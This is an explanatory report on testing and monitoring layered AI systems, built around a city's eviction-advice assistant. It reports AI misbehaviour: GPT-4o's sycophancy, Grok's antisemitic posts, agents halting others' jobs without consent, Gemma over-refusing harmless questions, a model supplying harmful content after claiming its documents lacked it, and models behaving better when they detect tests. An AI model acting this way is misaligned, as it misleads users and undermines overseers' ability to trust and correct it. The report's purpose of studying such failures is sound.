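| Instruct the model to avoid anything that reads like legal advice | State the law without predicting the outcome of a case; tell users what the assistant won't cover and where to ask | Integrator | Integrator, or the city through its contract | Integrator and city; tenants only if one of them publishes the prompt | Put 200 eviction questions to each version; lawyers count answers that omit court orders and answers that hide the omission |
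| Rank the integrator's instructions above the user's | Let users overrule the integrator on their own legal rights; require the model to disclose what it is withholding | Model company | Model company | Anyone, if the company publishes its rules | Have testers ask outright whether a landlord needs a court order; count how often the model answers, declines openly or changes the subject |

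## Testing whether the layers keep their values when combined

Some failures arise only when the layers are combined, so an integrator could test every layer of the housing assistant separately, get good results each time, and still have an assistant that fails tenants.

### Fair parts, unfair system

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, studied systems built from classifiers that are each fair in isolation. By their definition, people who are similar for the purpose of a decision should have similar chances of each outcome. Let *D*(*u*, *v*) be the distance between two people, where 0 means that they are alike in every way relevant to the decision. If *p*ᵤ and *p*ᵥ are their chances of a favourable decision, fairness requires

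|*p*ᵤ − *p*ᵥ| ≤ *D*(*u*, *v*).

Suppose a website has room for one advert. Ana and Ben are equally qualified for a job, so their distance for that purpose is 0, and the job's advertiser bids for each of them with probability 0.5. A household-goods advertiser bids for Ana with probability 0.8 and for Ben with probability 0.2, because Ana has just moved house. If their distance as likely buyers is at least 0.6, both advertisers are fair. But household goods bring in more money, so that advertiser wins whenever both bid. The chances of seeing the job advert are then:

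- Ana: (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.10
- Ben: (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.40

Ben is four times as likely as Ana to see the job. Dwork and Ilvento proved that fair classifiers can fail in this way for any two tasks on which people differ, no matter which rule settles the ties. The proof does not show that such failures are common. As evidence from practice, their paper cites Lambrecht and Tucker's finding that advertising meant to be gender-neutral reached people unevenly because other advertisers were competing for some groups.

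One remedy is to pick an advertiser at random and let only that one decide whether to bid. With even odds, Ana and Ben each see the job advert with probability 0.25. However, the space stays empty whenever the chosen advertiser declines. In this example, that raises the average share of empty spaces from 25% to 50%. Only the website can decide whether fairness is worth that loss, since neither advertiser controls the ties.

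Unfair parts can also make a fair system. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally qualified, but one college admits Ana with probability 0.5 and Ben with probability 0.2, and an equally good college does the reverse. Each college is unfair on its own, but if they decide independently, both applicants have a 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6 chance of at least one offer. Dwork and Ilvento use college admissions to argue that a test has to measure the outcome that matters to people, which may be getting into at least one college with enough financial aid to attend. For the tenant, that outcome is probably whether she learns about court orders before Friday.

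Sometimes the party people would hold accountable cannot detect the problem. An employer might check that its job adverts reach men and women equally, while other advertisers compete hardest for parents. Dwork and Ilvento point out that the employer may not be allowed to ask who has children, so it could not discover that parents rarely see its adverts.

### When one layer's bias offsets another's

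In their study of bias in RAG, Kim and colleagues went on from testing embedders to testing complete systems. They connected 40 embedders, 20 for gender and 20 for politics, to each of six language models, which made 240 systems. For each model, the lean of the answers changed roughly in a straight line with the lean of the embedder:

*R* = *s* × *E* + *L* + ε.

*R* is the lean of the whole system's answers, *E* the lean of the top document that the embedder retrieves, and *L* the lean of the model's answers when it has no documents. All three use the scale from −1 to 1 on which negative numbers mean a lean towards men or liberal views. The sensitivity, *s*, is the share of a change in the embedder's lean that reaches the answers. The error term, ε, covers everything else, such as how relevant the documents are. The results for one model, Llama 8B, were:

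| Topic | Model alone (*L*) | Embedder (*E*) | Whole system (*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | −0.52 | −0.25 | −0.62 |
| Politics | −0.85 | −0.43 | −0.50 |

On gender, the combined system leaned further towards men than the embedder or the model did alone. On politics, adding a liberal-leaning embedder to a liberal-leaning model moved the answers towards the centre. The separate scores in the first two columns were not enough to predict both results.

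A neutral embedder leaves the model's lean in place, so a balanced system usually needs an embedder that leans the other way. Without the error term, *R* is zero when *E* = −*L*/*s*. If *L* is −0.5 and *s* is 0.8, *E* must be 0.625. If *s* is 0.4, *E* would have to be 1.25, which is impossible because the scale ends at 1. Kim and colleagues found one model, Qwen 2 7B, that no embedder could balance on politics. But where sensitivity was high, an embedder with 109 million parameters could offset the lean of a Llama model with 405 billion.

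The error term is too large to ignore. Llama 8B gave balanced political answers with an embedder at 0.40 and scored −0.50 with the original embedder, at −0.43, so the slope between those two points is 0.50/0.83, or about 0.6. Ignoring the error term would put the required embedder at 0.85/0.6, or about 1.4, and an integrator that relied on this shortcut would wrongly give up on balancing the system. The error term must be about 0.6, more than twice the original embedder's contribution. The formula is therefore better at describing what happens when someone changes the embedder than at predicting a system's lean from tests of its parts. An integrator needs to measure at least two complete systems to draw the line, and a third to check that the relationship is linear.

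The political scores are also rough. GPT-4o-mini, which judged the documents' politics, agreed with human annotators 60% of the time in a small check, though the annotators agreed with one another only 64% of the time.

### Who may bias a part on purpose

Suppose the integrator finds that its model favours conciliation and asks the search company for an embedder that leans towards tenants' documents. The search company could reasonably object that its product would look biased in any test of the embedder alone. Other customers could also get bad results. In Kim and colleagues' political test, Mistral needed an embedder at 0.53 for the system to be neutral, while Llama 405B needed one at only 0.04. By the same two-point calculation, using Mistral's embedder with Llama 405B would make the system lean conservative by about 0.49. With the original embedder, Llama 405B had leaned about as far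 the other way, at −0.47.

The integrator should therefore make the decision, because it can measure the whole system, and the city should have to approve it, because it affects whose side the advice favours. They would also have to agree on a target. A target of zero makes sense if the aim is to name as many women as men, but an equal balance of landlords' and tenants' documents is a poor aim when the law plainly requires a court order. The choice record should name the model that the embedder is meant to offset. Otherwise an engineer could later replace the model and leave the embedder correcting for a bias that may no longer exist.

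### Safe models with safe documents

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested whether a safe model stays safe when it receives documents. Eleven models received 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia. A safety classifier judged the answers. For 94.7% of the questions, none of the five paragraphs contained a harmful answer. The table shows the share of unsafe answers when the models had no documents and when all five paragraphs were safe.

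| Model | No documents | Safe documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% |

Gemma's improvement is misleading, because with documents it also refused 22% of harmless questions.

An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful questions asked without documents, and that this carries over poorly to summarising sources. Some answers misused harmless information, for example by turning an explanation of how to counter climate change denial into a speech promoting it. In others, the model added its own knowledge, although its instructions limited it to the documents. Unsafe answers also tended to be more common when the model had more documents. An integrator that raises its cut-off from five passages to ten,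 hoping to include the one on court orders, should therefore repeat its safety tests.

The city should also check what those tests count as unsafe. The 16 categories in this study include the unauthorised practice of law, so an assistant that told the tenant her rights might score worse than one that sent her to mediation. A city that asked only for the lowest rate of unsafe answers could therefore favour assistants that send tenants to mediation, as hers did.

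An and colleagues could not control which documents the retriever found. In RAG-Safety-Bench, Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided this problem by giving the documents directly to the model. They asked five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions. The table shows how often the answers conveyed the harmful information.

| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated documents |
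|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Extra text alone does not seem to make models unsafe, since unrelated documents made them safer. But the models increasingly declined because the documents lacked the answer, rather than because the request was harmful, so this protection could disappear if one new page in the index supplied the answer.

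Results for documents on the same topic varied by model. By a majority vote of the study's three safety classifiers, three models were about as safe as without documents, or safer, while Phi became slightly less safe and Qwen clearly less safe. In one case, Qwen wrote that the documents did not contain the answer and then supplied it from its own knowledge.

This partly conflicts with the earlier study, in which safe documents made Llama 3 8B far less safe. Llama 3.1 8B, the successor to that model, became a little safer with documents on the same topic. The two studies used different questions, documents and scoring, so the model may not be the only reason for the difference. An integrator can't rely on either result and has to test its own model with its own index.

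### Teams of agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a calendar or a code editor. When several agents share a task, the layers include the agents' roles and the rules for passing work between them.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which would kill any patient the software missed. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both goals was impossible, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed patients to accept to save money.

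In the teams, a manager divided the work among eight coders who could not message one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Catching fewer cases also costs less, so the teams had in effect put more weight on money, although nobody had told them to.

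The second task was a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So a model's results on its own, or even in a team on another task, are a poor guide to how a new team will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Averaged across models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams of agents. The difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers allowed for whether any agent had tested the finished software, found the missed patients and tried to fix the problem. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because the model that labelled these behaviours had access to each run's outcome. On the news task, the explanation held up consistently for only one of the five models.

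Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a coder who was responsible for the finished system and could change any part of it. The companies behind the housing assistant share the coders' weakness because each can finish its own part without checking what happens to the tenant.

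The order in which agents speak can also change the outcome. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four agents assess invented credit applications one after another, in all 24 possible orders. The agents played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. With a small model, approval rates ranged from 67% to above 95% depending only on the order. They were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the effect. Elsewhere it gives a range of 59 points for small models, and it gives both 14 and 21 points for large ones.

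When the agents instead voted independently and a judge combined their votes, the order no longer mattered. But the small model then approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those from people with low credit scores. This system would have passed a fairness test that compared only approval rates between ethnic groups, even though it had almost stopped assessing risk. A larger model, Llama 70B, avoided the problem, approving 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores. Safety in these experiments therefore depended on both the scale of the model and how the agents interacted, which undercuts the paper's claim that it depends on interaction and not on scale.

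In other settings, each agent serves a different person. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared such teams with a single coordinator serving everyone. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams built on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, against 64% for the coordinator. When personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honored an individual's request about twice as often as the team did. In 94% to 99% of completed team runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in its context in only 47% to 67%.

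Simple rules helped, such as having the software block an order until the agent had read its messages. With that rule, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed honoured the request, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without it. In a clinic with no free appointments, instructions to book urgent patients promptly raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator, which had not received those instructions, had a success rate of 84.3%. Dividing work between agents therefore need not worsen the outcome if someone designs the rules for the whole group.

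A good group result can hide a value judgment. In the shared-budget test, agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, because the score measured the total value of completed work. Opus 5 agents never did this. Whether they were the better team depends on how much consent is worth, which the score doesn't include.

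### Does safety belong to the model or to the system?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. For example, a phishing email may look like any other email, because the harmful part is the web page it links to. The model that writes the email has no access to that page, so it would have to refuse to write any emails to avoid writing phishing emails. This argument is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider it weaker for bias and accidents, which are the bigger risks in the housing assistant. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either entirely.

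The retrieval studies support Cullen's position. An and colleagues concluded that the model that is safest without retrieval will probably also be the safest with it. Of the 55 possible pairs among their eleven models, 46 kept the same safety order once the models had documents. The three least safe models were the same in both rankings. In RAG-Safety-Bench, the classifiers rated Phi and Llama safest both with and without documents, but Qwen fell from third place to last when it had either a document containing the answer or documents on the same topic.

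Testing a model alone works well for rejecting bad models but is a poor way to choose among good ones. Without documents, the four safest models in An and colleagues' study gave unsafe answers to between 0.3% and 0.5% of the questions. With safe documents, the range was 0.7% to 7.9%, so the highest rate was about eleven times the lowest.

The dispute also affects who is accountable for a failure. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people like treating safety as a property of models partly because it would make accountability simple. A company would be liable if its model's safety guarantee failed, and otherwise not. Taken too far, though, the opposite view would let a model company blame every failure on its customers. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) offers a more useful division between upstream safety, which concerns a model's behaviour regardless of its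 application, and downstream safety, which concerns a system in its context of use. The city can ask the model company for upstream results and the integrator for downstream results, and neither set of results can substitute for the other.

### A test plan

The integrator and the city should first agree on which outcome to measure and what failure rate to accept. For the housing assistant, they could measure whether an answer tells a tenant facing eviction that the landlord needs a court order. The test questions should come from different kinds of people because, as *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues, safety depends on who uses a system and for what purpose. The integrator can then run the same 200 questions through each stage.

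| Stage | What to run | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer alone | The model with no system prompt or documents | Answers that omit court orders |
| | The retriever and ranker | Questions for which the passage on court orders misses the top five |
| | The classifier | Questions it blocks |
| Pairs | The model with the system prompt | Answers that omit court orders |
| | The model with the five retrieved passages, then with five unrelated ones | Answers that omit court orders; unsafe answers to a separate set of harmful questions |
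| | The classifier with the model's drafts | Drafts it blocks that state the law correctly |
| Whole pipeline | Everything, with the settings that residents will use | Tenants who would not learn about court orders, for any reason |

Suppose the model alone omits court orders in 20% of its answers. Adding the system prompt raises this to 30%, and adding the passages without the prompt raises it to 25%. If the two effects simply added up, the model with both would omit court orders in 35% of its answers. If the integrator measures 70% instead, the extra 35 points come from the combination. Without the prompt, the model may have filled gaps in the passages from its own knowledge, which the prompt's instruction to avoid legal advice then stopped. With 200 questions per run, and treating the runs as independent, chance could move the 35-point excess by about 12 points either way, which is too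 little to explain it. These measurements don't determine how to divide the blame for the excess between the two layers.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Five layers form ten pairs, and two candidate versions of each layer would give 32 complete systems. The integrator can start with the pairs in which one layer's output becomes another's input, but it should always test the whole pipeline too, because some failures occur only when three layers interact. It also needs contracts that let it disable or replace a supplier's layer during tests. When a layer changes, the results for the whole pipeline and for the four pairs that include that layer are out of date.

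## Detecting changes in values after deployment

An integrator can repeat its tests when it knows a layer has changed, but often it does not know. Suppose the housing assistant told tenants about court orders in March but had stopped by June. Someone may have edited a layer, such as the system prompt. The model provider may have changed the model without changing its name. Or every layer may be unchanged, but the landlords' association has published twenty new guides and the retriever now finds those first.

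Some changes are deliberate. In 2025 a user asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to fix that by morning, and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, as WUSF (2025) reported. People may object to that change, but they know whom to ask about it. Value drift is harder to deal with because nobody decided on the change, so nobody has a justification ready. The same tests can detect both kinds of change, and an up-to-date choice record helps to show which kind occurred.

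### An edited layer: Grok

In May 2025, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the company promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. xAI also promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock (The Intercept, 2025).

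Two months later, another change reached Grok, this time through code upstream of the chatbot. According to xAI's account, reprinted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July restored instructions that xAI had stopped using. Grok was again instructed not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to "keep it engaging". When the posts in a thread were hateful, Grok matched them, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler".

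The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day. xAI says it noticed the problem that morning, so at least three hours passed before the shutdown.

Publishing the prompt did not prevent confusion about what caused Grok's behavior. Outsiders saw that xAI had recently added and then deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and many blamed that line. xAI blamed other lines, which had entered the prompt through code. Integrators should therefore log the full text that reaches the model, because the prompt file may not contain all of it.

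xAI also stated that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a post quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). This is a reasonable explanation of the timing. If the model was the same on 6 July as on 8 July, the update explains why the behaviour started when it did, and xAI says it traced the behaviour to particular lines by experimenting with the instructions.

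But an instruction to match the tone of a post produces an antisemitic reply only if the model follows it, has learned what such a reply looks like, and has training too weak to stop it from writing one. Another model might have refused, or answered a hateful post politely. Musk blamed the model the same weekend, writing that after he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem in the system prompt, there was still "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025)). A few days earlier he had said that Grok was too compliant with users. xAI and Musk had now blamed the users, the code and the model.

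Solomon Messing, a researcher who used to work at Twitter, also suspected the model, arguing in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a more likely explanation than a system prompt. The interview came before xAI's account and concerned the deleted line, so it is weak evidence about what changed on 7 July. He also made a point that still holds: a developer wanting to prevent hateful answers would train the model against them, or at least run a classifier on its drafts, rather than depend on the prompt.

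The update probably explains the change, but xAI's evidence does not rule out that the model contributed. Giving several models the restored instructions and the same threads would help test this. If they all praised Hitler, xAI's statement would be much stronger. xAI was accountable either way because it supplied both the model and the instructions. In the housing assistant, the same statement would shift blame from the model company to the integrator, so the city should ask for that comparison before accepting the statement.

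### A new model under an old name: GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The model's name stayed the same, so it did not alert users to the change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under the name GPT-4o.

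OpenAI develops many small changes to training, tests them independently, and then combines them into one model. This update changed how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

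Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while two new signals each score the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the developer adds one new signal with a fifth of the total weight, the frank answer still scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If the developer adds both, each with a fifth of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. A team that tested the new signals separately would have approved both, because the frank answer scores higher in each test.

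The combined model performed well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. However, OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs-up clicks, so a model that had learned to earn them was likely to do well. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had instructed models to avoid it in its Model Spec and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

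By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch. This would apply even if the metrics looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected people to notice little difference.

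OpenAI wrote this account of its own conduct and described its explanation of the cause as an early assessment. The account is still unusually useful to a forum. ChatGPT's flattery was value drift, since nobody at OpenAI chose it, but someone decided to launch despite the testers' doubts, and a forum could ask why.

### How long an audit stays true

An integrator that rents a model cannot read the provider's internal test results and can only compare the model's answers over time. Facchini (2026) did this in *Auditing a Moving Target*, sending 248,400 requests over 13 months to models from five providers. The models decided whether to invest in a start-up and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same and the founders differed only in name, pronouns (matched to the name) and university. Each name suggested a gender and one of six origins. The universities were Harvard, Oxford,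 Tsinghua and less prestigious ones in the same three countries.

There were 36 names, and each appeared with all six universities, which makes 216 founders. Each model assessed every founder 25 times, or 5,400 requests per run. Facchini ran four models in September 2025, six in September 2026, and six again in October 2026, this time with five additional pitches. The main measure was the advantage of a famous university:

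*d* = (average investment for famous universities − average for the others) / *s*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the amounts. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave founders from famous universities €16,950 more on average, which makes *d* 0.47.

This advantage persisted on the original pitch in all 16 runs, across every provider and date. Across the six pitches in October, it was statistically clear in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini does not claim that the advantage is unfair, since a degree may give an investor useful information. The study used it because it was large and common enough to track.

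By the second September, only GPT-4.1 was still available of the original four models. Google had shut down one, Mistral had retired another, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn a DeepSeek model from the service that Facchini used. OpenAI has since announced that it will shut down GPT-4.1 in January 2027.

Facchini distinguishes two ways a provider can make an old audit misleading. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but changes how it runs, for example by adding a safety filter or changing default settings. In product drift, the provider removes the model or offers a different one under the same name. Anthropic's July 2026 redeployment of its Fable 5 model, with a new filter and the same weights, was version drift. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o fits the definition of product drift. Neither term means the same as value drift, because both include changes that a provider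 plans. A provider can decide to replace a model without intending the new one to treat people differently, or knowing that it does.

GPT-4.1 gave somewhat different results after a year, though its name had not changed. The advantage of a famous university fell from 0.47 to 0.37, and the advantage of founders with French names over those with White American names fell from 0.30 to zero. The prompts were identical character for character, so they cannot explain the difference.

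The evidence for this change is weaker than the size of the study suggests. Facchini tracked nine effects, and together they changed by more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.005). But no single effect had clearly changed under a stricter analysis that grouped the answers by founder name and corrected for making nine comparisons. The 2025 responses also had no record of which model produced them, so Facchini can show that the model name returned different results but not why.

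Random variation also makes changes in values hard to detect. The advantage barely changed in GPT-4.1 over the five weeks between the last two runs, but in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 it rose from 0.71 to 0.88 under the same model name. In GPT-5.6 Sol it rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. Facchini repeated the test only once for each model, which is not enough to establish how much each model's results normally vary.

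The replacement models give clearer results. All four pairs of old and new models differed across the nine effects, although three of the pairs were also a year apart. Among founders whom DeepSeek's model chose to fund, the advantage of a famous university shrank from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap in funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points over the same year. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported that the bias was fading. Mistral's *d* could mislead in the other direction. It rose from 0.23 to 0.51 even though the gap in euros fell slightly, because the new model's amounts varied much less, which reduced *s*.

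Facchini concludes that the whole class of models shares the bias, but that an audit result holds only for the date of the audit. An organisation could therefore audit a provider's successive models as a group, which would have correctly predicted the advantage here. Such an audit helps in deciding what to look for, but an investment fund could not have learned from it how large the advantage was in the model it was using, or that the advantage had moved from the amounts to the funding decision.

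Providers give limited warning of changes. The table shows how much notice they say they will give before retiring a standard model, and what happened to the models in the study.

| Company | Stated notice | Notice in practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still available |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days when it redirects requests | Only the removal date is known |
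| Google | None | 3.5 months |

OpenAI and Mistral gave half the notice they had stated. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or legal reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason. xAI was not in the study, but Willison (2026) quotes a customer who complained about getting less than two weeks' notice for a model released six months earlier. All of these notice periods are shorter than the year for which New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool.

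The companies also publish these periods on web pages they can edit. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes to a particular one, although privately negotiated contracts may be better. Providers often publish no date for changes to how they run a model. Even an announced change can be easy to miss. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which it disclosed in a changelog but not in the model's responses.

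An integrator can avoid most of this by running a model with public weights on its own computers, since nobody else can then change the model. The integrator would have to pay for the hardware and take over the provider's maintenance.

### The same layers with new inputs

A system's answers can change when only the world around it does, as happened with Grok 4, which xAI launched the day after the antisemitic posts. The model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web. It found jokes about "MechaHitler" that those posts had prompted and gave that as its surname. xAI fixed this by adding an instruction to the prompt not to trust outside sources about the model's identity (Willison, 2025).

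Google tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people. In February 2024, the generator was doing so even for historical scenes where this made no sense. Google explained that its tuning had failed to account for such requests, and that the model had also become more cautious than intended. The tuning may still have worked well for requests such as "a doctor" or "a teacher". DiResta recounts in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that the executive in charge paused the feature and apologised.

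The right answers for the housing assistant may change. If the city passes a law giving tenants sixty days' notice, an assistant that still gives last year's answers will be wrong. Its tests won't detect the error unless someone updates the expected answers.

### A monitoring procedure

Journalists at the New York Times have shown how outsiders can track a system's values. They asked Grok the same 41 political questions under several system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). An average score would therefore have hidden much of the change. A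 version of Grok for businesses, without these prompts, gave more neutral answers. The test was possible because xAI had published its prompts and let people use the model without them.

The housing assistant's integrator can set up something similar, starting with a fixed set of requests. It already has 200 eviction questions. The failures at xAI, OpenAI and Google suggest others:

- a tenant who wants praise for a reckless plan, such as withholding all rent out of spite;
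- a question that retrieves a page written in a hostile tone;
- a case where the usual advice is wrong, such as mediation with a violent landlord;
- pairs of questions that differ only in the tenant's name or language.

Practical requests work better than opinion quizzes for detecting changes in a model's values, because a model may refuse to answer a quiz. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so repeatedly when Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots.

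The integrator should then run the whole set on several days before launch to get a baseline for how much the results vary when nothing has changed. It should keep the answers, the full text sent to the model, the version of every layer and the model name in each response. It should count refusals as well as omissions, because a problem can move from one to the other, as it did with DeepSeek's investments.

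Next comes a limit that triggers a review. Suppose the assistant omits court orders in 10% of its answers at launch. If nothing changes and the answers are independent, the difference between two runs of 200 questions has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 200) = 0.03,

or three percentage points. A limit six points above the baseline, at 16%, would cause about one false alarm a year with weekly runs. It would catch a real rise to 20% in about 87% of runs, but a real rise to 16% only half the time. A limit of three points would catch smaller changes and cause about eight false alarms a year. The limit trades staff time against tenants who never hear about court orders, so it belongs in the choice record.

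The integrator should rerun the set whenever it changes a layer, a supplier announces a retirement or redirect, or the model name in the responses changes. It should also run the set on a schedule, because version drift may come without an announcement. A weekly run would have missed all 16 hours of Grok's failure, so the integrator should add a small hourly check. With 20 questions an hour and an alert at seven omissions, false alarms would come about every 17 days, and a jump in the omission rate to 60% would almost certainly trigger an alert within the first hour. A program can do this check by searching the answers for any mention of a court order, since lawyers can't read them every hour.

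Running the test set with both the live index and the documents saved at launch helps separate the three sources of change. If the answers change only with the live index, new documents are probably the cause. If they also change with the saved documents, and the integrator hasn't changed any of its own layers, a supplier has probably changed something, even if the model's name is the same.

Finally, someone has to be able to act on the result. OpenAI's testers had doubts but could not stop the launch. The integrator should name one person, and a deputy for nights and weekends, who can block a release or switch the assistant off without first proving what went wrong. The city should know who they are. They also need an earlier version to return to, but that version may no longer exist if the provider has retired the old model. In that case, the fallback could be a page with the court's phone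 number and the basic eviction rules.

### What monitoring misses

A fixed set of test questions finds only the problems its authors thought to include. OpenAI ran many tests but had none for sycophancy. Single questions also miss what happens over a long conversation or when an assistant remembers a user, and OpenAI found cases in which memory made sycophancy worse. The integrator can catch some of what the tests miss by having housing lawyers read a random sample of real conversations each month, with the tenants' permission and names removed.

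Small changes can also add up. If the integrator resets its baseline after every release, omissions can rise from 10% to 22% over three releases without exceeding a six-point limit, because each release adds only four points. The integrator should therefore compare each release with the launch results. If another model grades the answers, that model can change too. Regrading a batch of old answers will reveal this, because the answers themselves haven't changed.

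Some models detect that they are being tested and may then behave better. If the same account sends 200 tidy questions every Monday, they are easy to identify as a test. The integrator can spread the questions through ordinary traffic, match the spelling and length of real messages, and regularly replace some of the questions, though each replacement makes the results harder to compare with the baseline. If the assistant mentions court orders in 90% of the test answers but only 60% of the real eviction conversations that the lawyers read, the integrator should trust the lawyers' figure and find out why the two differ.

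## Tracing an outcome to the layers that caused it

An integrator can see from monitoring that answers have become worse without being able to see which layer is responsible. In early March 2026, Anthropic began looking into complaints that Claude Code, its coding agent, had declined. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waits. From 26 March, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April, a new line in the system prompt limited the length of replies, which, combined with other prompt changes, made the code worse. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad decline.

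Anthropic controlled all the layers involved and still took over a week to find and confirm the cause of the bug, partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. The housing assistant's layers come from four companies, so tracing a harmful answer there requires a procedure that all four accept, as well as records that someone started keeping before anything went wrong.

### The procedure

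1. Preserve the request, the output of each layer and the version of every layer.
2. Replay the request several times with the same versions, to check that the harmful answer comes back.
3. Swap one layer at a time for its earlier version, and replay the request again.
4. Swap the layers in combination.

Suppose a tenant complains in June about advice she received in May. The integrator runs her message through May's versions 50 times, and 40 of the answers give the same bad advice. It then repeats the runs with April's ranker, and only two answers do. Nothing else differed between the two sets of runs, so the new ranker was very probably a cause of the advice, though not necessarily the only one. If restoring April's prompt instead works just as well, the advice depended on both changes. The fourth step detects cases where either change alone is enough to produce the advice. The answers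 then improve only when the integrator restores both layers.

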